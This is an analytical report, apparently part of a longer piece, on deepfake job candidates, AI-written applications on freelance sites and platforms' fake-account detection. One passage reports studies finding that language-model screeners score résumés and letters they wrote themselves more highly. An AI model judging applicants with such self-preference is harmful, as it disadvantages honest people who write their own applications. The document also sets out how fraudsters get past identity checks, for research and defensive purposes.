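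Overall accuracy can also hide how many fakes people miss. Diel and colleagues calculated a second measure from odds ratios, which put detection at only 39%, or 40% for video. One likely reason for the gap is that people tend to believe what they see, so they do well on real items and badly on fakes. Averaging the two gives a higher figure than their accuracy on fakes alone. Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating the faults in a fake raised accuracy to about 65%.

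People may now be too quick to dismiss real voices as fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people on recordings of real and generated speech. The typical participant got about 67% right, and self-rated experts in information technology got 72%. But participants were worse at recognising real speech than at recognising most kinds of fake, apparently because they had become so wary. An equally wary recruiter would catch more deepfakes but also doubt more honest applicants, particularly over a bad connection. The hardest fakes to detect included those from commercial speech services, which anyone can buy.

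Average detection rates may also understate how convincing a determined faker can be. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues point out in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) that an attacker could test many fakes on viewers and keep the ones that nobody detects. Researchers' collections usually include weaker fakes, which raise the average. Operators who attend hundreds of interviews already get a crude version of the attacker's test, because they can see which personas get invited back.

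### Recruiters on live calls

Recorded clips are a poor substitute for a live interview, where the interviewer can ask the candidate to move or answer an unexpected question and the deepfake software has to keep up. Researchers don't seem to have tested recruiters on live deepfakes in a controlled experiment. The available accounts come from recruiters who noticed something wrong.

One recruiter, Liporazzi, told Fortune about a candidate whose eyes and mouth moved unnaturally and out of sync with the speech. She asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, and the candidate left at once, after 30 seconds on camera. She had recently seen a LinkedIn post about a very similar filter and wasn't sure she would have noticed otherwise. This fits the experiments in which training improved detection, though one person's recollection adds little evidence.

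Semafor's *AI avatars enter the job interview* (2026) reports that over about six months, Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, interviewed some applicants who appeared as animated doubles with copies of their voices. She found the avatars very realistic. According to The Next Web, she recognised them because every answer was equally polished. She ended the first of these interviews after about five minutes and has disqualified three candidates in all. The candidates may have been real people who sent doubles of themselves, so their identities weren't necessarily false. The cases also suggest that recruiters can detect an avatar from its answers when the video looks real, but a well-prepared human candidate could sound too polished as well.

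### Jake Moore's two job offers

The staged applications by Jake Moore of ESET are the closest thing to an experiment with real interviewers. Moore's invented candidates, Jack and Jackie Morris, each received a job offer. The interviewers did not know they were being tested, so they behaved more realistically than people who have just heard that some of the videos are fake.

The first company's chief executive knew about the experiment but its interviewers never found out, according to Moore's interview on Smashing Security's *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired*, a podcast episode that ESET sponsored. Moore knew the chief executive, got his agreement and told him about the offer afterwards. The chief executive wanted to tell the staff, but Moore asked him not to because he didn't want the interviewers to feel foolish. This explains why HRD reports both that the chief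 executive gave permission and that Moore told neither company it had been fooled. None of the published accounts mentions permission from the second company.

The accounts also differ on when the chief executive found out. On the podcast, Moore says he looked for a company that would let him do the test. Sievers writes that Moore told the chief executive only after he had been offered an interview and began to worry that he might be breaking the law. If the podcast account is right, someone senior at the company could have helped Jack get an interview, though there is no sign that this happened. In both accounts, the interviewers didn't know about the test when they assessed him.

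Jack applied for a sales job at £38,000 a year. He claimed to have taught for 14 years before moving into IT. Moore used his own voice, so the software only had to change his face. Someone from human resources and someone from IT conducted the first interview. One of them and another IT specialist conducted the second, which lasted at least 45 minutes. Jack gave a presentation that ChatGPT had prepared. The company offered him the job a few days later, and Moore turned it down.

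The claim that Jackie beat 261 other applicants mostly reflects the strength of her résumé, which AI may have helped to write, rather than the quality of the deepfake. The company invited only four of the 262 applicants to an interview, so the deepfake competed against three people. It only had to avoid arousing suspicion while Moore gave good answers.

Her first interviewer was an AI avatar. Moore says it spent about half an hour telling him about the company, and he then filled in a questionnaire to show that he had been listening. This stage doesn't seem to have included an identity check. According to Sievers, Jackie then had two interviews with people, the second with her future colleagues. Soar, an exhibition organiser who retells a report in The Times, adds that her references were also false. It isn't clear whether the company contacted them, but if it did, its reference check failed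 as well as its interviews.

Moore's two offers don't establish a success rate, because he applied for several jobs as Jackie. He says he "tried everywhere" and got a few interviews, but these accounts don't cover how the other interviews went. Even two offers from two applications would be quite possible with a success rate much lower than 100%. At a rate of one in four, for example, the chance of getting both offers would be about 6%.

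Moore is also an unusually capable impostor. He used to investigate cybercrime for the police, speaks English as his first language, gives talks for a living and rehearsed with colleagues. His results are good evidence that a skilled person can get through several interviews with a false face, but they provide little information about an average attempt.

In a test at Palo Alto Networks, a novice made a synthetic identity in 70 minutes. This test is more informative about beginners, and it shows that they can now attempt what Moore did. But there was no interviewer to fool, so it doesn't show how often a beginner would succeed.

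Moore's experience also gives some reason to doubt the most popular test for deepfakes, which is to ask candidates to put a hand in front of their face. This test exposed the candidate whom Liporazzi interviewed. Moore says the software he used a year earlier failed it, but the current version can make the problem look like a poor connection. Failing the test is still suspicious, but a candidate who passes it, or whose picture freezes, may also be fake.

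### Why laboratory results differ from hiring

Fakes are much rarer in most interviews than in experiments. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates are deepfakes, and interviewers judge both real and fake candidates correctly 57% of the time, roughly the average for video. They would flag about six of the deepfakes and about 426 genuine people, so only 1.3% of those flagged would be fake. If training raised their accuracy to 65%, they would still wrongly flag almost 350 people, and fewer than one in 50 flagged candidates would be deepfakes.

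No employer could reject 40% of its candidates on suspicion, so interviewers have to demand stronger evidence and therefore miss more fakes. They are also less alert than participants in an experiment, because most have no reason to ask whether AI is involved. Joos and colleagues think the detection rate they measured is probably an upper limit, because they told participants to consider whether AI had written the posts, which someone scrolling through LinkedIn has no reason to do.

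Other differences favour the employer. A participant in an experiment can't phone a former employer or ask about the weather in the town where a candidate claims to live, and questions like these exposed several of the applicants described earlier. Interviewers also spend far longer with each candidate and can compare impressions with colleagues.

The participants are often unlike recruiters. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of deepfake videos, recruited 195 people through social media and personal contacts. Almost 88% were aged 21 to 30, and each received a small reward for judging four videos. A recruiter who hires an impostor has more to lose, but higher stakes may not make people more accurate. Jakesch and colleagues found that paying for accuracy barely helped people judge text, and the human resources staff in the cover letter experiment did no better than chance.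 Stakes may matter more in live interviews, where a careful person can ask more questions.

At most 10% of the workers Okta tracked went on to a further interview, but this does not necessarily contradict the laboratory results, because interviewers can reject a fake for the same reasons as a genuine candidate. When a company interviews four equally good people for one job, each has a 75% chance of rejection, including a perfect fake.

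Preparation probably matters too. Moore spent months on each persona, while operatives in the cell that Nisos infiltrated averaged several interviews a day. To find out how often interviewers recognise fakes, researchers would have to send employers equally qualified real and fabricated candidates and compare how many of each reached the next round.

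## What AI-written applications do to hiring on freelance sites

AI-written cover letters can change hiring even when employers can't recognise them. Once employers know that anyone can produce a good letter in seconds, they have reason to trust all letters less, including those that people wrote themselves. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a large site for short remote jobs, which gave two teams of economists its records of applications and hiring.

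### Why a tailored letter can show ability

Economists call something a signal if employers can use it to judge a quality they can't see directly. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because only strong candidates find it worth sending.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong and half are weak. A strong freelancer's work is worth $150 to the client, and a weak one's is worth $50. A tailored letter improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth $10 to them. A strong freelancer understands the advert quickly and can write the letter in $4 worth of time, for a gain of $6. A weak one has to look everything up, which takes $15 worth of time. Writing the letter would lose them $5, so they send a generic one. The client can therefore assume that a tailored letter comes from a strong freelancer, and would pay its sender up to $150.

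If an AI tool then cuts the cost to ten cents for both groups, everyone sends a tailored letter. The client learns nothing from the letters and values every applicant at the average of $100, which hurts strong freelancers and helps weak ones. Weak freelancers will start sending tailored letters as soon as their cost drops below $10, so it doesn't have to fall nearly to zero for this to happen. A strong freelancer who still writes every word gets no credit for it, because the client can't tell.

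### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, workers apply for a job with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they want for the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 small coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Clients have little time to choose. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that clients receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

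Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare each proposal with the job advert and score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker understood its goal, and counted double. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for the first five. Galdin and Silbert rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

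By one estimate, before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores vary) higher on tailoring had the same advantage with clients as a bid that was $25.67 lower.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a tailoring score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
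| Value of a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

The later figures for tailoring and reputation come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, by which point workers had had time to adopt AI. The reputation score is the site's own rating, based mostly on past work and reviews.

Galdin and Silbert write in their summary that employers paid for tailoring before language models "but not after". This slightly overstates the change, since the later value of $14.85 is more than half the earlier one. More strikingly, before ChatGPT, hired workers whose proposals scored higher for tailoring were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review, but afterwards the score had no detectable connection with the result.

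This seems to be because a high score no longer requires effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher, although on average they applied only about a minute and a half after opening the advert. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Those written with it scored 11.9 on average, but the ones that took longer tended to score lower. Workers who took more time, with or without AI, still did better work, but clients could no longer tell this from the proposal.

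All these results are observed, but a comparison of two periods can't separate AI's effect on proposals from everything else that changed. For example, the number of applications per job more than doubled, and AI may have changed which tasks clients wanted to outsource. Still, the timing supports the AI explanation, because the same workers' scores jumped when the site introduced its tool, and clients began giving tailoring less weight soon after ChatGPT's release.

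### The simulated effect on strong and weak workers

To estimate who gained and who lost, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the site. In the model, a worker chooses a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e* that maximise

P(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − C(*e*, *a*)

Here P is the chance of winning the job, *c* is the lowest payment the worker would accept, and C is the cost of the effort, which is lower for workers with more ability *a*. The site's records show how bids and effort affected the chance of winning. Galdin and Silbert used these records to work out which values of *c* and *a* would make each worker's choices sensible, and then how much clients would pay for ability.

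They fitted the model only to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that gave clients no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers in the model tend to need higher pay, so they lose work when clients have little information besides price. The average winning bid fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the site fell by 4%. Clients lost almost nothing, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

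*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites the 19% fall as direct evidence from the site's data, but the fall is simulated and nobody has observed it. It is probably larger than the fall AI had caused by 2024, when clients still gave tailored proposals some weight. The simulation also doesn't let clients adopt new checks, such as a test. In the model, "ability" means only the kind that makes a tailored proposal easier to write, so a good programmer who hates writing proposals could count as weak.

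### What happened when the site introduced a writing tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines the site's writing tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The tool produces a proposal with one click. Only workers who paid at least $8.95 a month could use it, and clients couldn't see who had used it.

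Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They measured how much proposals changed among workers who had access to the tool and subtracted the change among workers who didn't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy season, but not the effect of anything that influenced one group more. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, and one group may have taken it up faster, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month. The groups were also quite different, since workers with access applied for about 19 jobs in an active week and the others for about two.

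The study measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the advert, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic proposals improved the most.

The effect on callbacks, which on this site means that the client starts a private chat, is much less certain. Access to the tool seemed to raise the chance of a callback by 5.2%, or 0.38 percentage points, but the result didn't hold up in checks on whether the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also looks too large, because access raised tailoring by only about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. That should have added less than 0.1 percentage points, even if clients had valued tailoring as much as they did before the tool. The tool may have helped in some other way, or the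 estimate may be too high.

Cui and colleagues also compared the whole market before and after the tool arrived. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Clients who had recently hired someone on the site adjusted more than those who hadn't. The link with callbacks weakened by 36% even among proposals written without the tool. Signalling theory predicts this effect for honest writers, although some of these writers may have used ChatGPT.

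Clients shifted toward relying on workers' reputations. The link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, although the link with final offers hardly changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or finished work, or in workers' bids and pay.

These results are more compatible with the simulation than they seem. In Galdin and Silbert's model, clients fill only about 1.5% fewer jobs. The large change is in who gets them, which Cui and colleagues couldn't test because they had no measure of ability. The two studies differ on pay, since the simulated winning bid falls by 5%. Galdin and Silbert's records, which run ten months longer, also show winning bids about 5% lower after ChatGPT, but the average of all bids fell almost as much, so something other than clients' choices may explain the drop.

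### Better letters without more interviews

Freelance jobs worth about $100 are a poor guide to ordinary employment. Abbas Nejad and colleagues studied applications for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo in two experiments run from Tilburg University. One experiment tested whether recruiters could recognise ChatGPT's help. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the paper in February 2026.

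In the other experiment, two recruiters from the relevant company graded each of the 137 students' letters without knowing which students had been allowed to use ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised the overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, though this effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The weakest letters gained the most. Letters from students with access had nearly 40% fewer language errors but used longer words and were harder to read.

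The recruiters rated how likely they were to interview each student on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were not clearly higher for students who had ChatGPT. Nobody counted actual invitations. The sample is also too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the margin of error runs from about a quarter lower odds of a better rating to more than double the odds.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain that ChatGPT mainly improved introductions and closings, whereas recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. But students also asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, and it improved that section by an estimated 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for introductions, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the explanation fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that before ChatGPT, clients would pay more when a proposal engaged with their job, but not detectably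 more for good general writing.

Researchers disagree about why letters become less useful. According to the Tilburg team, AI makes letters more alike because it helps weak writers most. Cui and colleagues also found that weak writers gained most. But on Galdin and Silbert's measure, proposals varied more after ChatGPT's release, probably because some workers used AI and others didn't. Clients could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could infer less about the worker from the tailoring.

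In the recruiter experiment, one group learned exactly which letters ChatGPT had helped to write. Among the best letters, these recruiters preferred the ones written without it. In *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* ("AI makes applying easier but matching harder"), the Tilburg team (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026) take this as a sign that recruiters still favour human writing. They suggest that mandatory disclosure of AI use could help, and nearly half the recruiters supported it.

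The evidence for that preference is weak. Recruiters who had heard nothing about AI preferred the same letters by almost the same margin, so the AI-assisted letters may just have been worse. This top group also contained only four letters. Requiring applicants to disclose AI use would do little about fabricated identities, because someone who lies about their name can also lie about using ChatGPT.

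### AI screeners that prefer AI writing

Employers who use AI to sort applications could give AI-written letters an advantage that human recruiters didn't give them. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it consistently gave higher marks to those it had helped write. It also invited those students to interview more often, Wicker and colleagues report. The human recruiters graded these letters somewhat higher too, so the letters may have deserved part of the advantage ChatGPT gave them.

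In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favor résumés they wrote themselves. Several models rewrote 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, then judged the different versions. Most preferred their own version to the human one, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for quality, with an estimated bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. The models were less consistent in preferring their own writing to another model's.

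In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If applicants with human-written résumés had a 20% chance of being shortlisted, those who used the model would have a chance of roughly 25% to 32%. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

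The advantage should shrink as more honest applicants use AI. Pagan and colleagues tested a market in which everyone uses it. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications out of 10. When the screening models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model raised scores by 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lowered them by 0.53. When they were also given the candidate's CV, the largest average gain was 0.12. By comparison, the gap between well-qualified and moderately qualified candidates was about 2.25 points on the CV alone. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

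The choice between AI models therefore seems to matter less than whether an applicant uses AI at all, though the two studies used different models and documents. Neither tested an employer's screening system, which may use other instructions or pass doubtful cases to a person.

Someone with a fabricated identity could benefit from this advantage over honest people who write their own résumés, and it costs almost nothing to get. Some of the advantage may come from false claims. Takano found that a model told to tailor résumés usually added claims that the originals didn't support. Xu and colleagues tried to keep each candidate's information the same, but an employer's software has no original to check against, so it could score an invented skill as highly as a real one.

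### Why good reviews are worth stealing or renting

Most of the applicants in these studies are presumably real people. The Tilburg letters came from real students. Neither Freelancer.com study tried to identify false accounts, so a worker who rents someone else's account appears in the data as its owner. The results therefore measure how much employers can learn from written claims, not how many identities are false.

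The results do show why that account is worth renting. As tailored proposals lost value on Freelancer.com, clients came to value a one-standard-deviation better reputation as much as a $46 cut in the bid, up from $28. In Galdin and Silbert's model, clients before ChatGPT valued workers in the highest reputation category about $87 more than those who had never won a job on the site, all else being equal. The average winning bid was $113. Some of the $87 reflects real differences in quality, but a new worker who rents a highly rated account could get the benefit without having earned the rating.

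Workers also have a reason to lie about where they live. In the same model, clients valued workers from European countries where English isn't the main language about $75 more than workers from South Asia. The model can't separate prejudice from differences in skill that clients had noticed. Either way, a false nationality could be worth nearly as much as a good reputation even before AI made proposals easy to write. The North Korean team whose database GitLab found most often gave its personas Serbian nationality.

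The North Korean workers described earlier already rent freelance accounts and buy verified ones. This trade began before ChatGPT and is more about getting access to an account than about its ratings. But if clients keep giving reviews more weight, buyers will have reason to pay extra for accounts with good reviews.

Galdin recommends that employers use live tests, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. Both are better evidence of skill than a cover letter. But a trial job is a weak check on identity, because a worker can use a false name or pay someone else to do the work.

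## How platforms detect false accounts

A platform such as LinkedIn or Upwork can examine the text, portrait and identity documents that a user supplies. It can also examine the user's behaviour, such as where they log in from and how often their bank details change. It can look for links between accounts, such as a shared photograph or internet address.

Links between accounts can expose fakes that look genuine individually. In 2022 the company ISOutsource noticed waves of new followers on LinkedIn and found more than 3,000 that claimed to work there and had photographs, descriptions or other details in common. An employee told the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that LinkedIn at first replied that the profiles broke no rules. Some scammers still create batches of recruiter profiles with copied photographs and similar details, according to TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years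 hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026). AI could make such batches harder to find by giving each profile a different face and description, though the accounts may still share a device or network.

An email address can link accounts on different sites. Okta looked up the address of JJ, the North Korean persona who claimed a stranger's LinkedIn profile. JJ had used it for job boards, scheduling tools and coding sites, but apparently for nothing personal. Okta considers this pattern a strong sign of an invented persona. Some honest jobseekers also keep a separate address for applications, so the pattern justifies further checks but doesn't prove that an identity is false.

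### Which warning signs AI removes

In the July 2026 joint alert, the U.S. Department of State, the FBI and their partners list nine warning signs for platforms and six for people who hire. Apart from their caveat about language, they don't discuss how AI affects these signs. The table gives AI's likely effect on each, with a few similar signs combined.

| Warning sign | Likely effect of better AI |
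|---|---|
| Errors or unnatural, machine-translated phrasing | Mostly removes it |
| Identity documents that someone has forged or edited | Weakens it, because AI can produce cleaner forgeries |
| Several accounts that use one identity document | Weakens it, because a new forgery costs little |
| Video that looks manipulated or doesn't match the photo ID | Weakens it as deepfakes improve |
| Refusal to join video meetings | Weakens it, because a deepfake lets the worker attend |
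| Signs that several people operate the account | Weakens it, because a model can keep the writing style consistent |
| False reviews of the account's own work | Varies the wording, but payments between the accounts remain |
| Frequent changes to names, contact details or bank accounts | Little |
| A payment account in a different name | Little |
| Several accounts on one internet address, or one account on several addresses within a short time | Little |
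| Unusually long logins or high working hours | Little |
| Rates below the market | Little |
| Requests for payment in cryptocurrency | Little |

AI mostly weakens the signs of a false account that depend on how a person looks or writes, and has much less effect on those that involve money, connections and time.

In September 2024, a North Korean was working through an Upwork account that a Ukrainian woman had registered. Her identity was genuine, so a document check would have found nothing wrong, but Upwork blocked the account for excessive activity after at least 19 hours of work. Heiner reports the case from the North Korean's chat messages in *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, an investigation published by the Security Alliance.

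Operators can avoid these signs without AI. The team whose database GitLab discovered used proxies to hide its real internet addresses and stored a huge number of answers to the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated accounts. Honest people can trigger the same signs when they travel, change banks or share a connection with another freelancer. The alert therefore treats an applicant as suspect only when several signs apply.

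### Detectors for AI portraits and text

In 2022, LinkedIn said it had built a deep learning model to catch profiles with AI-generated portraits, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *LinkedIn Adds Verified Emails, Profile Creation Dates* (2022). The model checks photographs when users upload them. A study reported by the Financial Times later found over 1,000 active profiles with such portraits, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn starts rolling out new verification and anti-scam features*. The model therefore missed some, but the share it missed can't be calculated because the number it caught is unknown.

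Image detectors learn the traces that existing image generators leave, so they may do worse on pictures from a new one. Okta ran two portraits of EM, the persona with hundreds of interviews, through several online detectors. Both looked artificial to Okta's staff, but the detectors' confidence ranged from mixed to high. A third picture was too blurred to judge. The tools classified the portrait on another profile in EM's name as probably genuine, and Okta suspects a different North Korean may have been using the same identity. The text detectors Wired tried on Margaux Blanchard's article also suggested a human author. These are single cases, so they can't establish an error rate.

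In May 2026 LinkedIn announced a system for finding generic AI-written posts and comments. AlternativeTo's *LinkedIn implements new detection measures to combat AI content and fake profiles* reports that the system identified such content correctly 94% of the time in early tests. The figure is LinkedIn's own and doesn't cover profiles. It also doesn't distinguish between AI posts the system missed and human posts it wrongly flagged. A wrong flag does the writer fairly little harm, since LinkedIn only limits how far a flagged post spreads.

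Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor test for false identities, because it would flag the many honest applicants who use AI on their résumés and miss someone who copied a stranger's photograph and career history.

Heiner suggests looking at how applicants present their identity documents. In the files he examined, forgeries usually lay on a flat surface, whereas real owners often held their documents, which produced natural shadows and folds. Upwork already asks users to hold their identity document next to their face. Better image generators will probably make this difference less useful, and it never helped against someone like Ana, who could hold up her own document.

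### LinkedIn's counts of fake accounts

LinkedIn publishes the number of fake accounts it blocks or removes. The figures below are from Engadget and from Fraud Blocker, which sells protection against advertising fraud. Both cite LinkedIn's transparency reports.

| Period | Fake accounts blocked or removed |
|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | 21.5 million |
| First half of 2022 | 22 million |
| Second half of 2022 | over 58 million |
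| All of 2024 | over 200 million |
| First half of 2025 | 83.4 million |

The 83.4 million figure is less than half of the 2024 total, although Fraud Blocker sees "no sign of slowing down". ChatGPT was released in November 2022, too late to explain much of that year's big jump. Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)* notes another peak in the first half of 2020. The counts rise and fall for reasons other than AI.

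LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the European Union in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (2026). The figure covers more than fake accounts, since LinkedIn's campaign against inauthentic activity also targets automated comments. Some of the rise may reflect better detection.

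Removal counts also don't show what the accounts were for. In October 2025 LinkedIn sued two software companies that it accused of using millions of fake accounts to copy members' data. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that LinkedIn usually blocked these accounts within hours, but that each could copy hundreds of profiles before then. If the allegation is right, millions of the accounts in the total were used to copy data, not to apply for jobs. A North Korean operator may need only one convincing profile, which would hardly affect the count.

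LinkedIn vice president Oscar Rodriguez says the company has stopped more than 80 million fake accounts at registration. In Help Net Security's *LinkedIn wants to make verification a portable trust signal*, he adds that it blocks 99.7% of detected fakes before a member reports them. That rate excludes fakes that nobody has detected. If LinkedIn found 997 fakes itself, members reported another three, and 500 stayed hidden, the rate would still be 99.7%, even though a third of the fakes had gone undetected.

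Most detection has to be automatic. LinkedIn's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) reports that the company has about 1,460 content moderators worldwide, or one for every 890,000 of its 1.3 billion members. Some fake accounts stay up until an outsider reports them. In *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed*, The Profiler, a volunteer who has hunted scammers since 2023, claims to have helped remove 7,000 profiles and argues that LinkedIn's marks of trust are easy to imitate.

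LinkedIn acts against North Korean accounts. Okta often finds that LinkedIn has already disabled a profile listed on a suspected worker's résumé, and LinkedIn has also removed one of EM's profiles. GitLab advises employers to treat dead profile links as highly suspicious. Such a link can alert an employer to an account LinkedIn has disabled, even if the employer doesn't know how LinkedIn detected it, but an honest applicant may also have deleted an old profile.

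### Upwork's checks and appeals

Upwork checks accounts when people register, post jobs and send messages. If an account looks suspicious, Upwork may restrict it until the user proves their identity or staff review it. Freelancers can also choose to verify themselves, and the number who had done so rose by 22% in 2025.

Proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% that year, according to Upwork (2026). Upwork doesn't define the term or give the number of proposals behind the percentage, and it presumably doesn't count people whose rented accounts it fails to detect. User reports of illegal content or broken rules also fell, from about 501,000 in 2024 to 241,000 in 2025, and the number that Upwork acted on fell from 199,000 to 80,000. These reports cover everything from scams to copyright, so they are weak evidence about false identities. Still, they suggest that the improvement isn't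 only a result of how Upwork classifies accounts.

Upwork's appeal figures are rare evidence of mistaken suspensions. In 2024 Upwork suspended 184,914 accounts. It received 9,894 appeals against permanent suspension and approved 4,054 of them, or 41%.

The share of all permanent suspensions that were wrong may differ from 41%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and Upwork may have given some rule-breakers a second chance. On the other hand, some honest users probably gave up without appealing. The suspensions were for many kinds of violation, so the figures don't measure how often Upwork mistakes a real freelancer for an invented one. Still, thousands of people lost their accounts under decisions that Upwork later reversed.

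### How people abuse verification badges

LinkedIn puts a badge on a profile when it has confirmed particular details, such as the member's identity, workplace or university. By September 2026 it had verified 115 million users and over 700,000 companies (Sunil, 2026, *LinkedIn rolls out new tools to combat fake profiles and work histories*). Those users are about 9% of its members, so the lack of a badge is only weak evidence that a profile is false. A badge may help in a job search. According to People Matters, verified profiles get 60% more views and 13% more responses from recruiters, although people who get verified may also be more active or better qualified.

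Fakers therefore have a reason to want badges. The North Korean team that succeeded in just over 40% of its verification attempts submitted false passports to professional networking sites. It made them with VerifTools, an illegal document service that American authorities disrupted in August 2025. The passports had watermarks because the team hadn't paid for the service, and it removed them with an automated Photoshop routine. GitLab doesn't name the sites that accepted the passports.

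A hijacker can take over a dormant account that already has a history and perhaps a badge. Amazon's security chief has described North Koreans doing this, and TechSpot reports that scammers posing as recruiters do it too. Social Media Today estimates that only about 30% of LinkedIn's members in the EU are active, so hijackers have many dormant accounts to choose from.

Other people rent accounts from their owners. In June 2025 Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* described Inmailers, a company that sent sales messages from the rented LinkedIn profiles of real, verified people. Its basic package cost just under $3,500 a month for up to 10,000 messages. Indicator found more than half a dozen competitors. These companies sell advertising, not false job applications, but they show that some owners will rent out a verified profile.

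North Koreans recruit account owners on Upwork, Freelancer and GitHub. Some also place false advertisements for virtual assistants or approach people on language-exchange sites, and Heiner found one who tried to recruit on a website for disabled people. The recruiter explains how to register and pass the identity check, and the owner usually keeps 20% of the pay. If the worker connects through the owner's computer, the person, document and internet address presented to the site are all genuine. Some owners may not know who they are working with.

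Since September 2026, LinkedIn members have been able to vouch that a colleague or classmate has the experience they claim. The person who vouches must have a verified profile, use a second login step and have been connected to the other member for at least a year. These conditions should stop someone from creating ten accounts and having them vouch for one another the same day. They would hinder the North Korean teams less, because those teams keep personas for years and already have them write testimonials for each other.

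A company can also remove people from its LinkedIn page if they falsely claim to work there. But the claim stays on the person's own profile, so a recruiter who looks only there will still see it. The tool covers full-time employees but not contractors, so it can miss personas with freelance careers. It wouldn't have affected JJ either, since the profile he gave recruiters belonged to a real employee.

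LinkedIn now lets other services, including Zoom, display its verification. Rodriguez says partners should treat this verification as one signal among several. On a video call, the badge shows that the account passed a check at some point, but not that the person on screen owns the account.

### How many flagged accounts are genuine

When false accounts are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it is far more accurate than a human interviewer. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 accounts are false, and its detector catches 90% of false accounts but also flags 5% of real ones. It will flag 45 false accounts and about 48 real ones, so roughly half the flags will be wrong. If only five accounts are false, the same detector will flag four or five of them and about 50 real accounts, so over nine in ten flags will be wrong.

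Upwork requires automated systems that judge job posts to be at least 95% accurate before they can permanently block accounts. Without a definition of "accurate", it is hard to know how much protection this gives. If it means the share of all accounts judged correctly, a system that never flagged anyone would meet the requirement when 5% of accounts were false. If it means that 95% of blocks must be correct, the rule is much stricter, but up to one in 20 blocked users could still be innocent.

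A second check can help a lot. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and the site acts only when both flag an account. With 50 false accounts, the site would act against about 40 of them and two real users. With five false accounts, it would act against about four of them and two or three real users. The site would miss more fakes, about 19% instead of 10%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the two checks tend to make mistakes on the same accounts. For example, a freelancer who works while travelling may log in from several addresses and change bank accounts in the same month, which could trigger both checks.

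Whether to act on a flag also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When five in 1,000 accounts are false, a site that bans everyone the first detector flags will ban about 11 real users for each false account. That makes sense only if a false account does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongful ban. A North Korean with access to a client's code might well do that much harm, but an invented profile that nobody answers would not. A banned freelancer can lose years of reviews, which have probably become more valuable as AI has made proposals less informative.

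Bans can also hurt victims of identity theft. GitLab published more than 600 email addresses and other details linked to North Korean operators, but it advised companies to investigate matches rather than block them automatically. The original owners may have regained control of some of the addresses.

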